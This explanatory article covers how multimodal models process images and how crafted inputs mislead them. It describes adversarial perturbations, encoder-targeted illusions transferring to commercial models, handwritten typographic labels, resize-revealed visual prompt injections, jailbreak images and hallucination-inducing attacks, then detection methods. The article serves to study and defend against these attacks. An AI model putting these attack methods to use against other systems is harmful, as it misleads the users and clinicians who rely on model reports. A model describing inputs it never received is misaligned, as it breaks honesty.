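# Telling real inputs from adversarial and confabulated ones in multimodal AI models

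## How a model takes in an image, and what "real input" means

A multimodal AI model accepts more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound or video. The best-known kind is the vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text together and answers in text. People give VLMs receipts to add up, screenshots to click through and medical scans to describe, and they treat the answer as evidence about the picture. That evidence can be unreliable because someone may have crafted the picture to make the model misread it, or because the model may describe something that wasn't in any picture it was given. The answer reads equally fluently in both cases, and telling them apart starts with understanding how the model turns an image file into text.

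### From file to answer

Suppose a clinic exports a chest X-ray as a 2,048 × 2,048 pixel image and sends it to a VLM with the question "Where is the nodule in this X-ray?" Gemma 3, a family of openly downloadable models that Google DeepMind released in 2025, is a convenient example because its specifications are public.

Besides pixels, an image file usually holds metadata, which may record a date, a device or the software that saved the file. The large commercial systems don't pass this metadata to the model. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide to sending images to Claude models, states that Claude receives no metadata, and OpenAI says that its models process neither metadata nor original file names. Unless an application copies those details into the text of the prompt, the model receives only the pixels from the file.

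A model rarely receives all of an image's pixels. Gemma 3's image-processing network accepts only squares of 896 × 896 pixels, so the software shrinks the X-ray to fit, leaving about 19% of the original pixel count. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that the fixed size can make text unreadable and small objects disappear, and offers an optional procedure that cuts a picture into crops and processes each at 896 × 896. Other systems set a budget instead of a fixed size. At its "high" detail setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would reduce the same X-ray to 1,600 × 1,600. The budget can shrink images that a user would expect to fit. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of a scanned A4 page of 1,075 × 1,520 pixels, which Claude models before version 4.7 shrink to 924 × 1,307 even though neither side exceeds the length limit. Resizing is silent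 by default, but a developer can have Anthropic's system reject an oversized picture with an error.

Next the software cuts the shrunken X-ray into a 64 × 64 grid of patches, 4,096 in all, each 14 × 14 pixels. A vision encoder (in Gemma 3, a network of roughly 417 million parameters called SigLIP) turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. Over many layers, it mixes information between patches, so that the vector for a patch at the edge of a lung also carries information about its surroundings. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the arithmetic for the next step, in which averaging over neighbouring vectors reduces the 64 × 64 grid to 16 × 16, leaving 256 vectors for the whole picture. Each one averages over an area that was 128 × 128 pixels in the clinic's original. If the X-ray spans 40 cm, that area is a square 2.5 cm across, so a 1 cm nodule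 contributes to one such vector or a few adjacent ones.

A projector, which in Gemma 3 is a single matrix multiplication, then converts each vector to the length the language model uses. The resulting vectors are called image tokens. The language model also turns each word or word fragment of a prompt into a vector of this length. An image token is another such vector, but it comes from the image instead of a word.

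Designs vary in the details. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small two-layer network that compresses each 2 × 2 block of encoder outputs into one token. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a design that roughly preserves an image's proportions instead of using a fixed square. In its worked example, 72 patches become 8 tokens. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no vision encoder. It feeds raw patches of 48 × 48 pixels through one matrix multiplication into the language model, so checks that read a vision encoder's output can't be used on it.

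The language model receives everything as one sequence. The usual order, according to *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025), is the developer's standing instructions, then the image tokens, then the user's question. From this sequence the model computes a probability for every item in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats the computation for the next. *Vision Inference Former* (2026) gives the step as a formula, which in words and slightly simplified reads:

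p(next word | image tokens, prompt, words so far) = softmax(W × h)

Here h is the vector the language model has computed at the current position, W is a matrix that turns h into one score per vocabulary item, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The formula gives each word a probability but doesn't record where the word came from. The image tokens, the prompt, and the parameters learned in training all contribute to h. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the language model as integrating visual information with prior knowledge about the world. That knowledge includes how things look. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) argues that language models pick up expectations about the visual world from text alone, before any training on images.

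Suppose a model is answering a question about an X-ray and has written "The nodule lies in the", and the next word is "right" with a probability of 0.70. If removing the X-ray but keeping the text lowers that probability to 0.10, the word came from the picture. If the probability only falls to 0.65, the model would probably have written "right" anyway, perhaps because the reports in its training data mention the right lung more often. The user reads the same sentence in both cases, because an ordinary answer includes neither the probabilities nor the source of each word. Asking the model for its reasons does not obviously help, since it generates them by the same procedure. Whether a model can track its sources internally is a separate question. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2026) defines source-modality monitoring as the ability to track and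 communicate which input a piece of information came from.

Sound and video enter in much the same way. Gemma 4's 12-billion-parameter version cuts audio into 40-millisecond chunks, each a list of 640 numbers, and projects them into the language model as it does image patches. Gemini 3 and 4 models also use one token for every 40 milliseconds of audio, or 25 per second, according to Google's *Media resolution* guide. They treat video as a series of frames, with 70 tokens per frame by default compared with 1,120 for a still image, so a detail that survives in a photograph may be lost in a video of the same scene. The discussion of X-rays below applies equally to a dead microphone, a cloned voice or a replaced camera feed.

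### Activations and probes

An investigator can examine a model's activations, also called its internal state, as well as its answer. Activations are the vectors that each layer of the network computes, one for every token. The language model in the largest Gemma 3 has 62 layers, so the 256 image tokens alone produce 62 × 256 = 15,872 vectors before the model writes a word. Investigators can save these vectors if they run the model on their own machines, but normally not if they use it through a company's interface.

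Researchers find out what the activations contain by training a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from them. For the X-ray, the property might be whether someone has altered the picture. The researchers would run a few hundred genuine and a few hundred altered X-rays through the model, save the activations at one layer, and fit a set of weights so that the weighted sum of a vector's entries is high for altered pictures and low for genuine ones. Then they would test the weights on X-rays they hadn't used for fitting.

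A probe's success would show that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it when it answers. A model can give a wrong report even when a probe on its activations classifies the input correctly. If every altered X-ray had passed through the same editing program, the probe might also have learned little more than to recognise that program's compression. Experimenters can also write into the activations instead of reading them, a technique called concept injection. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses this technique to test models' reports about themselves.

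### What "is it real?" can mean

Someone who reads a model's report on an X-ray and wonders whether it is real may be asking any of the following:

- Did an input arrive?
- Is the input what it purports to be?
- Does the report come from it?

People tend to run these together. They need different evidence, though, and a good answer to one of them settles little about the others.

Anyone with access to the request logs can check whether an input arrived, but the model's response may not show it. If an upload fails and the user's message still mentions "my X-ray", a model may describe an X-ray anyway. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) defines a mirage as a description of visual features when there is no image, given without expressing uncertainty or admitting to an assumption. The models tested did this often enough to make arrival worth checking separately. An input can also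 arrive only in part. Claude, for example, accepts an animated image but uses only its first frame, and shrinking an X-ray may remove a nodule before the image reaches the model.

"Purports" refers to a claim that somebody attaches to the input, for example by captioning it, filing it in a patient's record or plugging a camera into a certain socket. A computer-generated X-ray misrepresents nothing in a textbook that labels it as computer-generated. If somebody files the same picture as a patient's scan, it becomes a spoofed input, meaning one that misrepresents its origin. An adversarial perturbation makes the claim false in a different way. The picture did start as the patient's scan, but somebody has since changed its pixels, usually by too little for people to notice, to alter the model's output. This makes it an adversarial input, meaning one that somebody has deliberately made so that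 a model misreads it. A spoofed scan need not be adversarial, since the model may read a synthetic X-ray correctly, and a radiologist would also be deceived about its origin.

Harmless changes such as resizing and compression alter nearly every pixel of nearly every picture, so "unaltered" has to mean something like "free of changes that would mislead" rather than "identical to what the sensor recorded". This looser definition is harder to test. Models are also poor at judging where an image came from, and Anthropic tells customers not to rely on Claude to detect synthetic images.

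Grounding is judged one statement at a time. A statement is grounded if it depends on the supplied input and would change if the relevant part of that input changed. If the right lung in the X-ray were replaced with a clear one, the statement "there is a nodule in the right lung" should disappear. If it stays, the model took it from somewhere else. A hallucination is a confabulated detail in the description of an input the model did receive. In a mirage, the model describes a picture it never received. Asadi and colleagues write that hallucinations fill in details within a valid frame, whereas in a mirage the frame itself is false. Both are confabulated percepts, which are content that a model reports as seen or heard although no input supplied it.

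| The X-ray | Did an input arrive? | Is it what it purports to be? | Does the report come from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, and the model describes what it shows | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Altered by an adversarial perturbation | Yes | No | Yes, though from the added changes |
| Synthetic, filed as a patient's scan | Yes | No | Yes, if the model describes what it shows |
| Genuine, but misdescribed: the report adds a pacemaker that is not there | Yes | Yes | Not the pacemaker |
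| Missing, and the model describes one anyway | No | Nothing to judge | No |

In the entry for the perturbed X-ray, the model's report of a collapsed lung counts as coming from the picture because it depends on the supplied pixels and goes away when the perturbation does. A test that removes the picture will therefore detect a change in the answer. One could object that the relevant part of the picture for a collapsed lung is the margin of the lung, and that the answer does not depend on it. The objection has some force, and it shows how much the definition depends on what counts as "relevant". Still, the perturbation introduced the fault through the input, and inspecting the input is the way to find it.

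One case can fail two questions at once. The missing X-ray always does, because a report cannot come from a picture the model never received. A synthetic X-ray filed as a patient's scan can also fail both, if the model reports a pacemaker that the image does not show. An investigator who proves that the pacemaker is a hallucination still does not know whether the scan is genuine. Finding out that the scan is synthetic would not explain the pacemaker either, because the model might have added it to a genuine scan just as readily.

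A report can still be false when all three questions have good answers. A model can mistake a fold of skin in a genuine X-ray for the edge of a collapsed lung, which is an ordinary misreading, grounded in the picture but wrong. Conversely, a model that never received an X-ray will often be correct if it says "the heart is of normal size", because that is true of a great many chest X-rays.

### How a detector is scored

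A detector for any of these failures, whether a probe or something else, typically produces a score, and its user picks a threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. Take ten X-rays, four altered and six genuine, and a detector that gives higher scores to pictures it rates as more suspicious:

| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Altered | 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 |
| Genuine | 0.70, 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 |

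With the threshold at 0.50, the detector flags three of the four altered X-rays, a true-positive rate of 75%. It also flags one of the six genuine ones, a false-positive rate of about 17%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm, but the detector then catches only two of the altered X-rays. Lowering it to 0.28 catches all four but flags two of the genuine ones. Accuracy alone doesn't show this tradeoff. A detector that never flags anything is right about six of these ten X-rays but catches none of the altered ones.

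The AUC (area under the curve that plots one rate against the other) measures the detector without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random bad input scores higher than a random good one. Here, the 4 altered X-rays and 6 genuine ones form 24 pairs. The altered X-rays scoring 0.95 and 0.80 each score higher than all six genuine ones, the one at 0.60 scores higher than five, and the one at 0.30 scores higher than four. The altered X-ray therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUC of 87.5%. Random guessing would give 50%.

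The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a clinic cannot use it to choose a threshold or to predict how many false alarms that threshold will produce. Published results often give only the AUC. The number of test cases also matters, because with six genuine X-rays, a single one crossing the threshold changes the false-positive rate by 17 percentage points. Detectors also differ in what they score. Some score images, but a hallucination detector usually scores statements and a check for mirages scores whole answers, so two detectors with the same true-positive rate may be catching quite different things.

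## How crafted inputs make a model misreport what is there

Suppose someone wants a model to report a collapsed lung in a healthy patient's X-ray, without a radiologist noticing that the picture has changed. Finding the right change is an optimisation problem. Let x be the picture as a list of pixel values, y the correct answer, and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct one. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves:

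maximise L(model(x + δ), y), with no pixel changing by more than ε

The limit ε is a rough proxy for whether people will notice the change. This form of the attack is untargeted, because any wrong answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance, such as "collapsed lung", and looks for the change that brings the model's output as close to it as possible. Targeted attacks are harder, and most of the recent measurements below concern them.

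The search for a crafted input uses the same calculus as training. Training software computes how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss, then adjust the pixels to raise it.

### Why small changes are enough

The simplest case is a model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and reports a collapsed lung if the total is above zero. Suppose the model has five inputs with weights 0.5, −0.3, 0.2, −0.4 and 0.1, and a picture of a healthy lung scores −0.10, so the model reports it correctly. An attacker may change each input by at most 0.1. The attacker does best by raising the inputs with positive weights and lowering the others, because every change then raises the score. The score rises by 0.1 × (0.5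 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1) = 0.15, to 0.05, and the model reports a collapsed lung. In general, changing each input by e can move the score by e times the sum of the absolute weights.

That sum grows with the number of inputs, while the limit on each change stays the same. A greyscale picture of 896 × 896 pixels has 802,816 inputs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and every weight has a size of 0.001, a crafted change of 1/255 to each pixel, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, moves the score by about 3.1. Random changes of the same size typically move it by about 0.0035, because their effects mostly cancel out. The crafted change therefore moves the score about 900 times as far as noise that looks equally faint, which is why a model that handles grain and compression well can still fail on crafted inputs.

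In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed this arithmetic as the main cause of adversarial examples in general. They first tried it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although people could still read the digits easily. Neural networks aren't linear, but they argued that designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. One step of the pixel calculation made a nonlinear network misclassify 89.4% of digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training such a network on randomly perturbed digits barely helped, and it still misclassified 86% to 90% of the crafted ones. Training on crafted digits cut the error to 17.9%. Both results fit the idea that random changes cancel out while crafted ones add up.

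There is evidence against the strict version of this explanation. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the space of possible pictures and bend only at the borders between regions. If exact linearity were the full explanation, a picture and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they don't, and that the network bends more along the path between them than along a path in a random direction. The adding-up argument may still hold approximately, because a network's output can bend often along a path and still keep rising. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) supports the argument by proving that a single step of this kind flips the output of fully connected networks with random weights. Such networks have learned nothing, so at least some of the vulnerability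 doesn't depend on what a network learns from its data.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to the data. They define a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number, and call it useful if that number correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst change allowed within a set size limit. An animal's ears and tail are presumably robust features. They argue that photographs also contain many useful features that are not robust, such as faint patterns people never notice, and that a network learns these as readily as ears because training rewards only accuracy. On this account, an adversarial perturbation makes the faint patterns indicate a wrong label without changing the ears.

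In their main experiment, they build a training set whose labels look wrong to any person. For example, they alter a picture of a dog until a standard network classifies it as a cat, then label it "cat". They alter and relabel every picture this way, train a new network on the result, and test it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
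|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new label fixed by the old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing would give 10% accuracy. If the perturbations had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the second could have learned almost nothing about real photographs from them. The last row is more convincing because every dog in that training set gets the same wrong label. A network that relied on ears and tails would learn to mislabel dogs consistently and score below chance.

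This explanation also accounts for transfer, in which a perturbation computed for one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar photographs should pick up similar faint patterns. Ilyas and his co-authors trained five network designs on the mislabelled set, and the designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial pictures made for the original network.

The shared-features explanation doesn't cover every case. Its proponents acknowledge this and cite Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that don't transfer to other networks and from which a new network can't learn a good classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of the faint patterns are entangled with patterns that people recognise.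 The near-linearity and shared-features explanations are compatible. Near-linearity explains how tiny changes can add up to a large one, and shared features explain why the same change works on a network the attacker has never seen.

### What the attacker has to know

An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can run the pixel calculation directly. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read answers. Gray-box access lies in between, and *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) points out that it is common because many VLMs are built on vision encoders that anyone can download. The best known is CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Since the language model receives the picture only through its encoder, misleading the encoder may be enough. An attacker who can't obtain the encoder can craft the image on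 a surrogate, an open model used in place of the target, and hope that it also works on the target.

Some crafted images are meant to make a model drop its safeguards and produce content it would normally refuse. Kadvil and his co-authors distinguish these from misleading attacks, which produce output that sounds harmless but is false. Only misleading attacks matter to a reader who wants to know what was in the picture.

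### Moving an input next to the wrong caption

A classifier for cats and dogs has two possible outputs, so an attacker can only swap one for the other. A multimodal encoder places pictures, sounds and texts in one shared space, where a photograph of a dog, a recording of barking and the word "dog" should lie close together. An attacker can alter a picture to move it toward any point in that space, including the position of any sentence.

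*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) tested this attack on ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two open encoders that handle images, sound and text. The researchers gave each of 100 photographs a random target label and changed the pixels to bring the photograph's vector closer to the label's. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. In ImageBind, real photographs had an average similarity of 0.29 to their own labels. With changes of at most 1/255 per pixel, the altered photographs reached 0.57 with the target label, and ImageBind assigned that label to 93% of them. At 16/255, a common limit in this research, the success rate was 100% and the similarity was 0.96, more than three times the average for real photographs. An unusually close match between a picture and a caption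 is therefore no evidence that the picture is unaltered.

The error carries over to every system that reads the encoder's output, including systems the attacker knows nothing about. Zhang's team altered thermal images of street scenes so that their vectors moved closer to that of the text "A criminal with a gun", then passed the vectors to PandaGPT, a language model that accepts them. PandaGPT described something unsafe for about two-thirds of the altered images and for none of the originals.

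Sound is vulnerable in the same way. When the changes were small enough that the recordings still sounded like the originals, ImageBind matched all of the altered recordings to the attacker's label and AudioCLIP matched 99%. One recording of a barking dog was treated as a classical concert. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) presents a similar attack on Qwen2-Audio, an open model that takes audio, including speech, and answers in text. Its encoder is the public speech recogniser Whisper. The attacker computes one fixed sound pattern, intended to make the model transcribe a chosen command no matter who is speaking. The tests used unfamiliar speakers and accents and counted only exact transcriptions as successes. They covered only this model, so they don't show whether the pattern would work on a speech model with a private encoder.

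Zhang's team did test whether image illusions transfer between encoders, and found that it depended on how similar the encoders were. Illusions made on a CLIP-style encoder of the same design as ImageBind's fooled ImageBind every time but AudioCLIP only 1% of the time. Illusions made on two designs at once fooled ImageBind 100% of the time and AudioCLIP 90% of the time, although the AudioCLIP version in that test was only partly trained and the fully trained one resisted. The team also attacked Titan, a commercial Amazon encoder whose workings are secret. Only 3% of the illusions transferred directly, but using Titan's responses to refine the images raised the figure to 42%, at a cost of about a dollar per image. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) reports that re-creating the input with a generative model before encoding it reduces the success of such attacks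 on ImageBind to nearly zero.

### Transfer to current commercial models

The companies behind the leading VLMs keep their encoders private, which should make attacks harder. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, measured how much protection this gives. They took 1,000 pairs of pictures and altered the first picture in each pair so that several public encoders would give it features like those of the second. In August 2026, they asked three commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, to describe both pictures, and had GPT-4o rate the similarity of each model's two descriptions from 0 to 1. They counted an attack as successful if the rating was at least 0.5, which means roughly that the descriptions share a subject.

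| Model | Best earlier attack in the comparison | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

So keeping the encoder secret gives little protection against an attacker who can use several public ones. The success criterion is lenient, since two descriptions can share a subject and differ in much else. Still, complete replacements do occur. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows altered pictures that the researchers submitted through the ordinary browser versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. All three models described a panda as a dog, and a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. With a picture of a bird, the replacement was less complete, and the descriptions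 drifted towards metal and scissors. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often such replacements happen.

Newer models seem to be safer against old attacks. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack and reported success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. When Jia's group ran M-Attack on 2026 models, it succeeded in 28.5% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 53.5% on Claude Opus 4.8. Different images and scoring may account for some of that drop, but *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which used another kind of attack, also found the GPT-5 series more robust than GPT-4.1. However, new attacks bring success rates much of the way back up, as the table shows, and a new release is not always more robust than the last. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026)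 reports 69.2% success on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on its successor, Claude 4.7. A success rate therefore describes only one attack on one model at one time, so a low rate for last year's attack is weak evidence that a model is safe today.

Ordinary file compression doesn't remove the effect either. In a smaller test by Jia's group, on 100 pairs and six commercial models, JPEG compression lowered the average success rate only from 85.5% to 80.3%. People often miss the changes too. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants judged only about 30% of the images from two such attacks to be altered. A model can evidently notice something odd and still describe the image wrongly. In the same paper, OpenAI's o3, which can zoom into a picture while reasoning, marked the centre of an altered image as uncertain and inspected it, but its final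 answer was still close to the attacker's target. In another response, it called something in the picture "glitchy".

### Words that override the object

The attacks described so far need computation and at least a surrogate model, but a typographic attack can be made with a pen. The attacker writes a misleading word and places it in the scene, and the model reports the word instead of the object. *QuISE* (2026) traces the discovery to Goh and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that misleading labels could override the depicted object in CLIP's classifications. Later work linked this to the way CLIP's image encoder mixes written and visual concepts. This mixing probably helped the encoder learn from captioned web images, because the words in a picture often describe what it shows.

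*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock with a note reading "taxi". It also includes a copy of each photograph with the word covered up. Across 99 CLIP-type encoders, the visible word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The accuracy of one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders fell from 99.2% to 33.9%.

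VLMs that answer in text did better, but unevenly. LLaVA, an open family of VLMs, uses that same CLIP encoder at every size, so its versions can be compared fairly cleanly. With the note in view, the 7-billion-parameter version was right about 58.4% of the photographs and the 34-billion version about 84.9%, so a larger language model can partly make up for an encoder misled by written words. But accuracy didn't always rise with size. The 12-billion version of Gemma 3 scored 52.0%, below the 4-billion version's 58.1%, while the 27-billion version reached 81.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 91.1% and GPT-4o 96.8%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the question gave them only two options, the object and the written word. A model free to answer "a clock, with a note that reads taxi" might have made fewer mistakes.

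The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model, only to make a reasonable guess that it can read. The attack carries over from one model to another because it exploits reading, a skill developers want all of them to have. It also doesn't require editing a file, since handwritten words had much the same effect as words the researchers typed into the photographs digitally. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) applies the attack to household robotics, using printed stickers that could make a robot pick up the wrong thing. This is an awkward case for someone checking whether an input is genuine, because the photograph is unaltered and the word "taxi" in the model's report really does come from it.

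A model may also treat words written in an image as an instruction instead of a label. Anyone who looks at the image can see the words, unless they appear only after the software resizes it.

### Pictures that change when they shrink

When software shrinks a picture for a VLM, it replaces groups of neighbouring pixels with weighted averages, and different groups can have the same average. For example, two pixels with brightness 100 and 100 average to 100, and so do two with 140 and 60. At full size, the first pair is plain grey and the second is part of a visible stripe, but they are identical after shrinking.

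In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) turned this into an exact construction. They make two images for which the same question has opposite correct answers, but whose differences disappear completely during resizing, so the model receives the same numbers for both. Further reasoning can't help, and neither can a second model that checks the first one's work on the same resized image. In every case, average accuracy across the pair will be exactly 50%. Building a pair requires the resizing configuration, but not the model's weights or any queries to it. This method produced such pairs for 17 of the 20 configurations they examined. They built the pairs to measure failures of perception rather than to cause them, but the same failure would affect anyone relying on a detail that resizing happened to erase. It affects any model with the same resizing step.

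Older image-scaling attacks hide content that appears only once the picture has shrunk. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) created images containing instructions that models couldn't read at 512 × 512 pixels but could after drastic shrinking. The attack succeeded in an average of 58.75% of cases across four closed models. The figure dropped to 17.68% when the images shrank only to 128 × 128 pixels, and to 5.60% at 336 × 336. In a test with web agents (models that operate a browser), the hidden instructions changed the agent's behaviour in only about 4% of cases. Gemma 3 processes images at 896 × 896, so this attack matters mainly for thumbnails and other very small copies.

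### Patterns in the physical world

An attacker can also mislead a machine by changing the scene in front of its camera. The camera works, and nobody has touched its feed. Many vehicles and robots judge distance with two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them, and a larger shift means a closer object:

distance = focal length × spacing between the cameras ÷ shift

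With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, an object that shifts 25 pixels between the two images is 20 metres away. If the object has stripes that repeat every 25 pixels, the software may match a stripe in one image with its neighbour in the other, measure a shift of 50 pixels and calculate a distance of 10 metres.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests of this weakness by Sara Rampazzi's team and two Japanese universities. When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, an autonomous vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of the car by enough to trigger braking. They found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, so an attacker would need to know little more than that the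 machine uses two cameras. The university's announcement gives no success rates for comparing the systems. Rampazzi also points out that the problem can occur without an attacker, because an ordinary fence has stripes. These systems estimate depth and do not write descriptions, but a VLM that received the wrong distance as an input would have nothing to indicate that it was wrong.

### Images that make a model invent details

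Most of these attacks replace one reading of an input with another. Others make the model describe an image's real contents and then add things that aren't there. *Mirage in the Eyes* (2025) does this through attention, the mechanism that sets how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. Some tokens, known as attention sinks, receive a lot of attention but carry little information about the image. The paper links them to a common pattern in which an answer starts with an accurate description and then has less and less to do with the image. The crafted images strengthen that tendency, and the model invents objects, properties and relationships in prose that reads as well as before.

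To create such an image, the attacker needs an open model whose attention they can inspect and manipulate. The images also worked on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, both now old. The largest increases were 10.90% for sentences containing hallucinations and 12.74% for hallucinated words. This effect is much weaker than making a model report a panda as a dog, but it may be harder to spot because most of the description remains correct. Despite the paper's title, these errors are hallucinations rather than mirages, because the model did receive an image.

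Some crafted inputs make a model more likely to invent details, and the resulting errors are both adversarial and confabulated. Suppose a crafted X-ray leads a model to add a pacemaker to its report. The error is adversarial because the model would not have reported a pacemaker from the clean X-ray, and inspecting the image might reveal the crafted change. It is also confabulated because the attack only made invention more likely, and the model supplied the pacemaker. The attacker need not have chosen that detail, and nothing in the image need resemble a pacemaker.

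## Detecting altered images from the image and the model's response

Someone who alters an X-ray to fool a model usually optimises only the model's answer to that exact picture. The alteration has side effects that the attacker may not have checked. Blurring the picture slightly may change the answer, or the picture's vector may be far from those of ordinary X-rays. Detectors of altered images measure these side effects. An attacker who knows which one a detector measures can add it to the optimisation, so it matters whether the attackers in a test knew about the detector.

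### Low confidence

A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and the simplest detector flags an image when the highest probability is unusually low. This can work because some attacks stop altering the image as soon as the label changes. A photograph of a ship altered in this way might get 48% for "truck" and 45% for "ship", whereas the top two probabilities for an ordinary photograph of a ship would rarely be so close.

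An attacker can defeat a check for low confidence by continuing to alter the image after the label has flipped. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) measured the confidence of image classifiers under eleven attacks. Its CIFAR-10 model averaged 92% confidence on ordinary pictures. The average fell to 73% under DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest border between labels, but was about 98% under the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attacks, which look for a small change that produces a chosen wrong label. A low-confidence alarm would therefore have caught many DeepFool pictures, but the CW pictures would on average have seemed less suspicious than genuine ones.

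Confidence is also harder to interpret when a model answers in text. A VLM may split its probability between "a ship" and "a large boat", so low confidence may only mean that the answer can be worded in several ways.

### Disagreement after a harmless change

Xu and his co-authors proposed comparing the model's output before and after a change that should not matter, which they called feature squeezing. If g(x) is the list of label probabilities for picture x, the score is:

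score = sum over all labels of | g(x) − g(squeezed x) |

Suppose a model gives an altered picture a 90% probability of being "cat" and 10% of being "dog", but gives the squeezed copy 20% and 80%. The score is the sum of the differences, 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, on a scale from 0 to 2. The operator sets the threshold using only ordinary pictures, so that no more than 5% of them exceed it.

One way to squeeze a picture is to reduce its number of colour levels. Keeping 4 bits per channel instead of 8 leaves 16 levels, spaced 17 apart on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A pixel that an attacker has brightened from 100 to 104 rounds to 102 either way. Another way is median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it and so removes isolated specks. Xu and colleagues ran several squeezers and used the highest score. These are the shares of successful attacks they detected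 on ImageNet photographs:

| Attack | 4-bit colour | 2 × 2 median smoothing | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of fixed size (FGSM) | 3.8% | 35.8% | 43.4% |
| Repeated small steps (BIM) | 8.9% | 42.2% | 64.4% |
| Nearest border (DeepFool) | 38.1% | 71.4% | 78.6% |
| CW, small overall change | 91.5% | 89.4% | 91.5% |
| CW, large changes to few pixels | 72.7% | 98.2% | 98.2% |

Across all the attacks, the best combination caught 85.9% on ImageNet, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 98.2% on handwritten digits.

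The crude attacks were the hardest to detect. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) suggests that CW attacks are easier to detect because they change the picture as little as possible, which makes the result fragile. The arithmetic of rounding is consistent with this. If an attacker brightens every pixel by 4, roughly one pixel in four crosses a rounding border, but each of those jumps by 17, so the average change is still about 4. Rounding therefore scrambles a perturbation without shrinking it on average, which may be enough to disrupt a finely tuned change but not a blunt one that pushes many pixels in a direction that helps the attacker.

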